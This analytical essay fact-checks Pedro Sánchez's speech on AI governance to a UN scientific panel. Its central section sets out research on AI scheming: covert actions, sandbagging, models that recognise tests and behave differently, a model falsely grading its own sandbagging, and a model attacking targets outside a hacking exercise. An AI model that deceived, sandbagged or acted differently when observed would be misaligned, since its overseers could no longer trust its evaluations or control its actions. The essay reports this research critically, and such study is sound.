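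The expired treaty was New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026, after Washington failed to answer a Russian offer to keep observing its limits informally. The two countries now have no legally binding limits on these weapons.

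Sánchez almost certainly meant New START, because he had made the same appeal in Munich on 14 February, using the treaty's correct name. In that speech (*Speech by the President of the Government of Spain, Pedro Sánchez*, 2026), he asked the nuclear powers to negotiate and sign a new START treaty to continue the one that had "just expired". He ended with the call for moral rearmament that he repeated in Madrid, so the Madrid passage looks like a shortened version of the Munich one.

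Sánchez made the mistake first, twice calling New START a non-proliferation treaty in Spanish. The translator then chose a verb that fits New START but not the treaty he had named. The error came at an awkward time, because the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were due to begin a review conference in New York on 27 April, five days after the speech.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is less reassuring when it refers to the right treaty, New START. Governments did limit nuclear weapons, and the world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000. But New START covered only two countries and ended when they failed to replace it. Anyone who wants to govern AI by treaty has to expect the same problem.

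Nuclear weapons are also a poor example of a technology whose effects depend on control and use. Winner calls the atom bomb inherently political because any country that has one, democratic or not, needs a rigid and secretive chain of command to keep it safe. Nuclear weapons can also do damage when nobody uses them, because of what they are made of. In Munich, Sánchez himself recalled the American bombs that fell on Spain by accident in 1966. A bomber collided with a tanker aircraft over the village of Palomares, and the conventional explosives in two of its four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the land.

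### Social media as a "failed state"

Sánchez credited "María" with the phrase, but he had been using it for at least five months. On 19 November 2025, he told a media forum in Madrid that social networks were an "Estado fallido" (failed state) ruled by tech oligarchs instead of warlords, and promised to refound it (*Intervención del presidente del Gobierno en la IV edición del Foro 'Metafuturo'*, 2025). He used the image again in Dubai on 3 February, describing a place where "laws are ignored and crimes are tolerated", according to La Moncloa's *World Governments Summit 2026* (2026). On 1 March he was a little more careful, saying that social networks "may be the closest thing to a failed state today", according to La Moncloa's *Mobile World Congress Welcome Dinner* (2026).

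Comparing social media to a failed state suits Sánchez's complaint about lawlessness, but a failed state is normally one that can no longer govern its territory. Sánchez said in Madrid that social media had growing resources and economic power. Meta can remove a post or close an account anywhere in the world within seconds. It is more like a strong state whose rules Sánchez dislikes than a weak state with no rules.

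Sánchez also made a better argument against neutrality in his November speech than he did to the Panel. He said that companies design their algorithms to maximise attention, and that these algorithms amplify extreme content. If so, the harm comes partly from a choice the company made before anyone posted anything. In the same speech, he acknowledged that social networks had given a voice to people in undemocratic societies, so he wasn't claiming that the design does only harm.

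Experiments partly support this argument. Feed ranking clearly affects what people see, but its effect on what they believe is harder to find, at least over three months. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) found that Twitter's ranking algorithm showed users more angry and hostile political posts than a chronological feed would have, and that users didn't prefer the political posts it picked. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. Those users spent less time on the platforms, but their political views became no less polarised.

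In Dubai, Sánchez announced that Spain would make it a crime to manipulate algorithms and amplify illegal content. Such a law would cover the people who design and run platforms as well as those who post on them, which makes sense only if a platform's design isn't neutral.

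## The study of AI models that call their supervisors "watchers"

Sánchez ended his speech with the only study of AI models' behaviour that he cited. He said it found that advanced models call the humans who monitor them "watchers" and act differently when observed. In the government's English version, he called this "disturbing" and concluded that AI "decides for itself" when to follow the rules.

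### Which study he meant

Sánchez did not give the study's title, but his description fits a joint study from September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, presented in Apollo's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* and OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*. The word "watchers" comes from the reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model. In *OpenAI Tries to Train AI Not to Deceive Users*, a report for the news site Futurism, Tangermann quoted o3's line "In development, watchers might be reading these instructions" and explained "watchers" as a word for the models' "human overlords". Sánchez's reading is close enough to this explanation that his speechwriters may have worked from press coverage.

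He could also have meant a follow-up, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, who both co-wrote the September study. It came out in March 2026, a month before the speech, which fits his "recently" better, and it discusses the word "watchers" directly. But it appeared on OpenAI's research blog, and Sánchez credited Apollo Research as well as OpenAI, so the September study is the more likely source.

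### How the experiment worked

The researchers were looking for early signs of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, explained in a talk, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, that current models don't scheme coherently enough for anyone to measure it directly. The team therefore measured covert actions, which OpenAI defined as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". They put models into short scenarios, perhaps five to ten steps long, in which a covert action would help the model reach some goal, but they never told it to take one. They found covert behaviour in o3, its smaller relative o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and xAI's Grok 4.

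They then trained o3 and o4-mini to stop. Their method, deliberative alignment, teaches a model to reason from a written set of rules. The main rule forbade covert actions and strategic deception, and others told the model to report violations and to refuse a task if it couldn't comply. The training had three steps:

1. The researchers showed the model the rules, gave it tasks, and kept only the answers in which it had both acted properly and reasoned from the rules.
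2. They trained the model to reproduce that reasoning and those actions without the rules in front of it.
3. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. They rewarded only its actions, because rewarding good-looking reasoning can teach a model to write whatever the grader likes.

All the training tasks involved one kind of covert behaviour. The model received a task that it couldn't complete without breaking a rule it had been given. The right response was to refuse and raise the problem. A model could have passed by refusing everything, so the researchers mixed in nearly identical tasks that could be completed honestly.

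The tests covered much more than the training did. The 26 evaluations had over 180 settings in total and included sabotage, cheating on tasks and sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Different researchers built them independently, so that a good result would mean the training had carried over to new situations. The table gives the share of samples in which each model acted covertly, and the share in which it wrote that it was being tested.

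| Model | Covert actions, before training | After | Mentions of a test, before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions fell about thirtyfold in both models. The rates are deliberately conservative: about six people spent days reading the reasoning behind every suspected case, and counted only those where the model had clearly written that it would deceive someone. Hobbhahn estimated that a looser count might double the figures. In the cases that remained after training, the models sometimes ignored the rules or quoted a rule and then broke it. Very occasionally, a model made up a new rule requiring it to lie.

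The improvement also persisted when the researchers trained o4-mini further on tasks such as coding. This training used over 100 times the compute of the anti-scheming training, but the model's rate of covert actions rose only from 0.3% to 0.8%.

### Where "watchers" appears

A model's chain of thought is the text in which it works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI hides o3's from users but let Apollo Research read it for the project. The longest transcript was about the length of *Macbeth*, and the text is hard to read because the model skips filler words and uses "disclaim", "vantage" and "overshadow" with nonstandard meanings. It did both before the anti-scheming training. Hobbhahn doesn't know why, but he suspects the cause was earlier training that penalised long reasoning.

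"Watchers" is a milder example of this odd vocabulary. For OpenAI's follow-up, Schoen and Nitishinskaya used five of the test settings to compare versions of the model from different points in o3's original training, before any safety training. Early versions rarely used the word. Later ones used it more often, and more often to refer to something outside the story of the test, such as a person or system that might be checking the result. The use of "scoreboard" and "aggregator" changed in the same way. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe the direction of the change but give no figure for it in their text.

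"Watchers" is one of several loose terms for oversight, which can be a person or a program. Sánchez's translation has some basis, since the watchers in the line Tangermann quoted are reading something and are probably people. But he presented "watchers" as the word the most advanced systems use for their human supervisors, when the evidence comes from o3 and earlier versions of it. The word is also ordinary English for people who watch, though it sounds more sinister in a speech than "monitors" would have.

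Other words are also easy to misread. The testing organisation METR reported that GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, sometimes recognised that it was being tested but named the wrong tester, such as Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya reply that this may not have been a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or testing.

### What changes when a model thinks it is in a test

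The evidence is much better for Sánchez's other claim, that models behave differently when they are aware of being observed. The nearest thing researchers can measure is evaluation awareness, an AI model's ability to tell, or its tendency to say, that it is being tested. The table counts only what the models wrote, and only when they mentioned a specific kind of test, such as one of their honesty or their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend). A remark that "this might be a simulation" was too vague to count.

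Comparing the samples that contain such remarks with those that don't would show only a correlation. The most artificial scenarios might prompt the most remarks about tests and also give the model the least reason to deceive. In that case, behaviour would differ between the two groups even if the remarks had no effect.

The researchers got around this by editing o3's reasoning. They removed passages that mentioned a test and had the model write replacements until no trace of the idea was left. The rate of covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted remarks about a test into reasoning that had none, the rate fell from 24% to 18%. The scenarios were the same in each comparison, so the remarks themselves very probably affected the model's behavior.

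The effect is only partial, however. When its own reasoning included a reminder that this might be a test, o3 still acted covertly 18% of the time. In the talk, Hobbhahn asked why the rate didn't fall to zero but didn't give an answer. One possible reason is that models misjudge what a test rewards. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that a model can recognise an alignment test and still wrongly conclude that it should follow dangerous instructions.

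The result also casts some doubt on the thirtyfold improvement, because the trained models mentioned tests more often. But even if the trained o3 would otherwise have acted covertly every time it mentioned a test, that would explain only 4.5 points of its 12.6-percentage-point fall in covert action. For o4-mini, the same assumption would explain 5.5 points of an 8.4-point fall. The rest came from better behaviour or from awareness that the models didn't write down, and these figures don't show which.

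Safety training wasn't the main source of the awareness. During a part of o3's original training meant only to make it more capable, the share of samples that mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, even though that part included no alignment tests. Apollo Research took this as a sign that future models could be much more aware of tests than those in the study.

### "Decides for itself"

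Sánchez spoke of models being "observed", but the editing experiment was about tests, which are made-up situations. Observation is broader, because a developer can also observe a model doing real work.

One of the scenarios comes closer to his version. The researchers asked o3 to grade a transcript in which it had sandbagged an earlier test, and told it that the model would not be deployed if anyone discovered the sandbagging. Sometimes o3 answered honestly only because it had worked out that the situation was a test. In rare cases, it accepted the developers' claim that nobody could check its reasoning, and graded the transcript falsely. Nobody had given it a goal that called for this, so of the study's results, this one best supports saying that a model "decides for itself".

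The phrase still suggests more purpose than the researchers found. According to Apollo Research, the models often guessed wrong about what a test was for, their covert behaviour was mostly a reaction to the situation, and there was no evidence that they were pursuing longer-term goals of their own accord. In many scenarios, the researchers made the task conflict with the rules, so the model had to fail at one or the other. The models often considered several possibilities in their chain of thought without reaching a clear conclusion, so it is difficult to name a single reason for what they did next.

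Sánchez also left out the main result, that training greatly reduced the behaviour. If a page of rules and some practice can cut o3's covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, its developers have a lot of influence over when it follows rules. That point would have suited the rest of his speech better than the conclusion he drew, because he had been arguing that companies make the decisions about AI. Outsiders could examine o3's reasoning only because OpenAI let them. But OpenAI did let them, and it helped publish unflattering results about its own models, which doesn't match how he had described these companies.

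Sánchez's phrase "the most powerful artificial intelligence in history" was out of date. The tests were done before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and o3 was a year old when he gave the speech.

### Test settings and ordinary use

The 13% figure is weak evidence of how often o3 deceived people in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to make covert actions useful. Apollo Research calls them "non-typical environments". They are good for finding out whether a model is capable of such behaviour and whether training reduces it.

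OpenAI also tested the training on conversations that resemble real use of ChatGPT, including ones where the chatbot might falsely claim to have fixed a user's code. Deception fell from 31.4% to 14.2%, a much smaller improvement. The 31.4% isn't an everyday rate, because the test used prompts that might provoke deception. The test's method also differed from that of the other tests. OpenAI doesn't fully understand why the training helped less here. The models may have found the staged scenarios easier to recognise as tests, in which case the thirtyfold figure overstates the training's effect.

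Schoen and Nitishinskaya looked at actual use for what they call metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone might grade or monitor it, beyond anything in the task itself. They confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations sampled from OpenAI's internal coding work and about 0.03% of replies sampled from ChatGPT. These figures count only cases that a monitor flagged and a person then checked, so the true rates could be higher. The model did not show that it knew it was in real use in any of these cases.

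OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it had no evidence that its deployed models could suddenly begin "significantly harmful scheming". That is still a fair reading of the study, but a year later the company acknowledged that earlier models had misbehaved more severely in what it calls the Hugging Face incident, which arose from very difficult hacking exercises. Models that do long tasks with real tools have more opportunities to cause harm than chatbots do.

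### Newer models

Evaluation awareness soon became much more common than in o3. Hobbhahn reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, showed it in 54% of samples on Apollo Research's strictest measure and in 80% on the next strictest. He said he could no longer trust the numbers from its tests. Anthropic similarly declined to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 from a set of extreme scenarios, such as blackmail and attempted murder, because the model had so often recognised them as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025).

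The March 2026 follow-up shows that awareness and good behaviour don't always rise together. It compares o3 near the end of its capability training with the version that OpenAI released. In a test of whether the model would falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7%, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. In a test of sandbagging, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%. The researchers warn that metagaming may have fallen in the first test only because the model stopped writing such thoughts down, and they were still working on a way to tell whether it had.

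Developers reported similar problems through the summer of 2026. Forkast, citing OpenAI's documents, noted that GPT-5.6 Sol verbalized metagaming more often than GPT-5.5. In June, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 5's expressed evaluation awareness was "significantly higher than in prior models". It called the rates for the more capable Claude Mythos 5 "significant, and not always verbalized", so counting remarks in the chain of thought misses some evaluation awareness.

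The most detailed recent figures are in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks that accompanied its release in September. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents and had Astra redo the last step of each in a simulated workspace. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these simulations, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. Some of that gap is due to the mix of models, but it also suggests that models can sometimes tell a simulation from real work even when it is built from real tasks.

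Astra committed 53% fewer serious violations than its predecessor in the simulation. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. So the improvement doesn't seem to depend on the models' expressed awareness of being tested, though unspoken awareness could still play a part.

Apollo Research also tested Astra, over three days, and was more cautious. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo Research concluded that, given this level of awareness and the short testing time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

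All these figures come from reading models' chains of thought, and that method is becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain incriminating information, and that Astra has more control over what it writes there. If a future model mentions tests less often, it may be less aware of them, or it may notice them without writing that down.

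The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, sometimes for good reasons, and the institute couldn't yet tell how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly takes to be fake, the result is much less worrying. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had described parts of a real environment as simulated before they overstepped their limits.

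## The call for a moral and multilateral response

Sánchez offered the Panel as the answer to AI models that behave differently when someone is watching. "Este panel, esta sala, es nuestra respuesta" ("This panel, this room, is our response"), he said. The Panel doesn't test models or supervise anyone, so it makes little sense as a technical remedy. But the meeting was a good example of his wider proposal that countries should govern AI together.

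Sánchez asked for common rules based on shared principles and democratic accountability, with all nations on an equal footing at the UN. He wanted governance in the hands of peoples rather than "un reducido grupo de personas" (a small group of people). He did not say what the rules should require, who would enforce them or what would happen to a company or country that broke them.

### Moral rearmament

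Sánchez based the moral part of his proposal on a play on words, saying that with so much talk of rearmament, people should also rearm themselves morally. The phrase suited a leader who had objected to the word "rearm" and was under pressure to spend more on weapons. In March 2025, the European Commission had proposed ReArm Europe, a plan to raise up to 800 billion euros for defence. Sánchez objected to the name, and the Commission soon began calling the plan Readiness 2030. On 7 May, he reported to Congress on Spain's security and defence needs (Sánchez, *Intervención del Presidente del Gobierno ante el Congreso*, 2025). At the NATO summit that June, the allies set a spending target of 5% of GDP by 2035, while he insisted that Spain could meet its military commitments with 2.1%.

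The American minister Frank Buchman made the same play on words in 1938, when he founded a movement called Moral Re-Armament as Europe was arming for war. There is no sign that Sánchez was thinking of him. Buchman was clearer than Sánchez about what he expected of people, and gave his followers four standards: absolute honesty, purity, unselfishness and love.

Sánchez's version has much less content. He mentioned protected rights, legal certainty, trust and a humanist outlook, which few governments would say they oppose. He didn't say whether the police may use facial recognition in the street, or who is responsible when a model gives a patient the wrong diagnosis. He was more specific in Barcelona seven weeks earlier, when he condemned the pressure on Anthropic over military uses of its models.

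In November 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, so a shortage of shared principles isn't the main problem. The recommendation says nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, which goes further than anything in the Madrid speech. But it is not binding, and governments that endorsed it have continued to build surveillance systems. Another statement of principles would probably have the same weakness.

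### What the Panel, the Dialogue and the Lab can do

Besides its annual report, the Panel can publish shorter briefs on particular subjects, and its co-chairs can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. They gave their first briefing on 19 June 2026. According to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript, the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for more than 130 developing countries, asked whether the first report would contain concrete recommendations. The EU asked how the Panel would tell governments that the evidence called for action without exceeding its mandate. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. Sánchez had hoped the Panel would go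 "where regulation cannot", which is an ambitious goal for a body that will not recommend regulation.

According to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*, the Global Dialogue meets for up to two days a year and covers subjects such as safety, human rights and open-source AI. Governments can use it to find out where they agree, but would have to negotiate any binding rules elsewhere.

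The resolution that created the two bodies limits both to the non-military domain, and the EU's AI Act also excludes military uses. Sánchez began his argument with AI that ends lives in war, which none of these instruments covers. Spain had tried to address military AI separately. In New Delhi in February, Sánchez said that Spain had just hosted a summit on responsible military AI (La Moncloa, 2026). Only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit signed its declaration, and the United States and China did not.

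The AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia works on standards. A standard usually describes in detail how to do something, such as test a system for bias, and companies can generally ignore it until a law or a customer requires it. At an event reported by the Global Network Initiative, the moderator argued that standards and community norms can give direction while regulation follows. That is a sensible role for the Lab if regulation does follow.

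Sánchez dated the Panel's creation to 2024, the year of the Global Digital Compact, instead of 2025, which makes these institutions look quicker than they were. In New Delhi he had dated it too late, congratulating the UN on creating the Panel "la semana pasada" (last week), when the UN had only appointed its members that week.

One of the main doubts about global AI governance is whether the UN can act quickly enough. The Panel's first meeting in Madrid came 19 months after the Compact. The Panel's report cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would have become roughly 7 to 27 times longer while governments were setting up the Panel.

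### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

The EU's AI Act is the only instrument Sánchez mentioned that companies have to obey. As he said, negotiators agreed it under the Spanish presidency, in December 2023, although the final votes came in 2024. China already had binding rules on generative AI by then, so Europe was first only in having a broad law common to many countries.

The Act's requirements depend on the risk. Since February 2025, it has banned a few practices, including social scoring. It sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that select job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers whose models exceed a certain amount of training compute must also assess and reduce serious risks. The maximum fine for breaking the rules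 on general-purpose models is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. A company with annual sales of 400 billion euros could be fined up to 12 billion.

Three months after Sánchez praised the framework, the EU had delayed part of it. Tanner and colleagues report that a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moved the main start date for the high-risk duties back 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. The transparency rules took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. Because of the delay, a Spanish job applicant rejected by an algorithm has less protection today than the Act originally promised, though data protection and equality laws still apply.

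European companies had also wanted a delay, so this one doesn't prove that American companies control European law. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause, arguing that the rules were unclear and that they needed time to prepare. Their argument had some merit, because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late. European standards bodies approved the first of them only around the middle of 2026.

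### Whether the companies have to agree

Sánchez said it would be very hard for regulation alone to steer AI towards society's goals without "el acuerdo de las empresas" (the agreement of companies). The official translation has "backing", which is weaker. A company can back rules that others have made, but if the rules need its agreement, it has something close to a veto, which is a strange thing to offer an oligarchy that serves "its own exclusive interests".

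He may have meant only that regulators need the companies' cooperation, and there is good evidence for that. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says in its preliminary report that developers of the most capable AI models design most of the safety tests themselves, and that government experts mainly see the results those developers choose to share. Without independent testing like that for medicines and aircraft, safety depends largely on the developers' goodwill. A law can require them to disclose more, but officials still need to understand what they receive, and most governments lack the staff for that.

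The AI Act shows that governments can need companies' cooperation to regulate AI without needing their consent. In 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code that explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. The best way to reconcile Sánchez's two statements is probably that elected governments decide whether to make a rule, and companies can help work out how to follow it.

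The UN has given companies a larger role than that. Carme Artigas, formerly Sánchez's secretary of state for AI, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, co-chaired the advisory body that recommended the Panel. In July 2026, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, helped launch a commission on AI that brings together heads of state and executives. Its members include Manyika, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Andy Jassy of Amazon and Brad Smith of Microsoft, according to Tanner and colleagues. The executives bring knowledge and money, and some of their companies' interests overlap with the public's. But anyone who believed Sánchez's account of the oligarchy would expect the UN to keep more distance from these companies.

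### The American objection

On 12 February 2026, just before the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members, the American representative asked for a recorded vote and objected to the Panel "with sovereignty in mind", according to a United Nations press record. Lauren Lovelace of the US mission called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. She said "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", as WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported.

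The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 member states didn't vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Ukraine supported the Panel but was worried about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

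American policy seems to have hardened over the preceding months. The resolution that created the Panel passed by consensus in August 2025. The United States was willing to oppose a resolution alone that day, since it cast the only vote against a separate one on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, according to the United Nations. A month later, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI".

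This objection is weak against the Panel, since a group of scientists that makes no recommendations can't dictate anything, but it is stronger against what Sánchez wants. He described the Panel and the Dialogue as an architecture "to govern" AI, and common rules would limit what national governments may decide. American officials also worry that authoritarian states would help write any UN rules, and it is hard to see how a body that includes every state could prevent that.

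The Panel's supporters gave different answers. Spain said that AI creates an interdependence that no country can govern alone. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, asked for international frameworks that include developing countries fairly. The EU stressed that the Panel needed scientific excellence, independence and integrity to be credible. Only Spain's answer directly addresses sovereignty, and it is least persuasive to the United States, the country most able to govern AI by itself.

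Governments can also support the Panel without supporting common rules. In June, the Arab Group welcomed the Panel but stressed that states have a sovereign right to make their own AI policies and that ethical frameworks should respect each country's values, according to UN Transcripts. Its members could vote with Spain on the Panel but against it on surveillance or free expression.

The United States still cooperates internationally, but it prefers to choose its partners. Its Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals, had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026, including the EU. China is building a rival, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July, 29 countries, none of them Western, signed the agreement to establish it.

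### Common rules without the United States

Countries can regulate AI products sold on their territory, wherever the models are trained. If a large market sets strict rules, a global company may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make two versions of a product. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the EU's influence of this kind the "Brussels effect". Most of ChatGPT's users live outside the United States, so a group of countries with the same rules would have considerable bargaining power over OpenAI.

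A company can also withhold a product. In July 2024, Meta said it would not release a new image-and-text model in the EU because it found regulation there too unpredictable. The threat to withhold a product is less effective against fifty countries than against one, which is a good argument for Sánchez's common rules even if the United States never accepts them. These rules would be most useful for problems that arise where people use AI, such as a biased hiring system or a chatbot that harms children.

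They would do much less about risks that arise while companies build the models. If about three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States, other countries' inspectors would have no right to enter most of the large data centres. They couldn't limit a training run there or find out what a company does with a model it never releases. A Spanish ban wouldn't protect Spain if such a model helped criminals attack its hospitals' computers. Under an American executive order of June 2026, the federal government can see new models up to 30 days before release if developers agree, but no other government gets access.

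Washington can also press other countries to exempt its companies from common rules, as it did with tax. In 2021, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% for large multinationals. Trump rejected the agreement in January 2025, and Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied it to American companies. The other G7 members agreed in June 2025 to exempt American multinationals from the main parts of the system, and the wider group of countries accepted this in January 2026. Those countries had a detailed agreement and national laws to implement it, far more than the Global Dialogue has.

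Including the United States has drawbacks too. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024, and the Biden administration signed it. But during the negotiations, the United States and some other countries had pressed for an exemption for private companies. The final text lets each country decide how to deal with these companies, which leaves a large gap in the treaty's coverage of the oligarchy Sánchez describes.

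UN rules that put all members on an equal footing would also exclude Taiwan, which isn't a member. The country is essential to AI because it makes nearly all the most advanced chips. In its own report, the Panel places ASML "in Europe" and Nvidia in the United States, but the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC "in East Asia".

The UN could still do useful work without American help. One participant in a discussion organised by Tanner and colleagues said its most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions rather than create new ones. Countries could, for example, pool their few experts to test models, or report accidents in a standard way. Others at the discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems.

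### The Panel's preliminary report

The Panel had less than three months between the Madrid meeting and its deadline. In Madrid, the members settled the report's structure and scope, and their discussions led to a small editorial group drawn from all seven working groups, as Bengio told the General Assembly in June. At the launch on 1 July, Guterres told governments "do not wait" and warned that the longer AI advanced without shared rules, the less say they would have in the outcome, according to UN News (2026).

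The Panel supports much of what Sánchez said about concentration. It found that private companies produced 91% of the notable AI models of 2025, and that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release are therefore made inside companies. The three largest suppliers of models to other software developers reportedly have over 60% of that market. This market is narrower than the one Sánchez described, where five companies held almost 60%, but it is more concentrated.

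According to the Panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI computing clusters. The Panel cites the list by Pilz and colleagues, which is probably also the source of Sánchez's 74%, so its figure does not independently confirm his. One caption describes the United States as hosting close to 75% of "global" compute, which, like Sánchez's claim, applies a figure for known machines to all machines.

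The report gives less support to his claim that one country dominates. American institutions produced 59 of the notable models in 2025 (55%), Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. The report says that companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. It also counts ASML and TSMC, neither of them American, among the companies with at least 80% of the world market for their products.

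The strongest support for the speech concerns dependence. According to the report, most UN members depend on systems they can't build, inspect or fully adapt, and many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Countries that rely on foreign models and cloud services may gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards and safeguards. The report also refers to the "coercive power" of withdrawing access to compute. This is close to what Sánchez seems to have meant by silent colonialism, including his point about Europe, but the report's findings don't use the words "colonialism" or "oligarchy".

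More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, while a quarter of the world's population is offline. The report adds that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. It also says that access isn't enough if a system works badly in the user's language. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides", so a clinic might be safer not using it.

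Such examples also support Sánchez's claim that no technology is neutral. The Panel says that AI systems optimised for engagement and scale "are not neutral", because they embed mainly English-speaking and Northern assumptions. Two weeks earlier, the EU had told the General Assembly, on behalf of Spain and its other members, that technology isn't inherently good or bad and that everything depends on how people use it.

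Sánchez said that an oligarchy was already forming. The Panel says more cautiously that concentrated AI "could enable authoritarian capture", and it raises concerns about democracy and human rights. It also points to governments, not only AI companies, as a source of the danger. It cites a study of 37 countries in which language models gave more favourable ratings to countries with tighter state control of the media, possibly because state media had shaped the training data.

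It is also cautious about Sánchez's call for the UN to host and concentrate the debate. It counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and finds little evidence of how well they work. It calls a UN-based platform for governments, scientists and developers "one promising option" alongside existing summits and standards bodies.

Some of this caution comes from how the members worked. Ressa told the General Assembly that 40 people who have to agree "build toward the center", and that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". So if the report leaves out a word like "oligarchy", that doesn't mean every member would reject it. In June, the EU asked the co-chairs how they handled conflicts of interest among members with ties to technology companies. On 8 July, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in *Tech Policy Press* that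 the report did not establish the Panel's independence.

### The meeting in Geneva

The Panel presented its report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* says delegations from 163 countries attended, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports over 3,000 participants, including more than 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. On either count, far more governments were represented than the handful that usually discuss advanced AI.

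The United States took part, but only at working level. Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU warned against a race to the bottom. According to IISD, Guterres set out four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. He also repeated his call for controls on autonomous weapons, although the Dialogue can't address them.

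The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with computing power, skills and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. This matters for Sánchez's proposal because a government with few data centres may want common rules mainly for the chips and training they could bring, and may care much less about restrictions on what companies build.

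The Geneva meeting ended with a summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, rather than a treaty or a set of commitments. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence" in four areas. Participants broadly agreed that AI has great promise and wide-ranging implications, that gaps in computing power and skills determine who benefits, that human rights, especially children's, need protection, and that nobody can govern AI alone. The summary calls the UN a "distinctive convening platform", which is much less than the common rules Sánchez had asked for.

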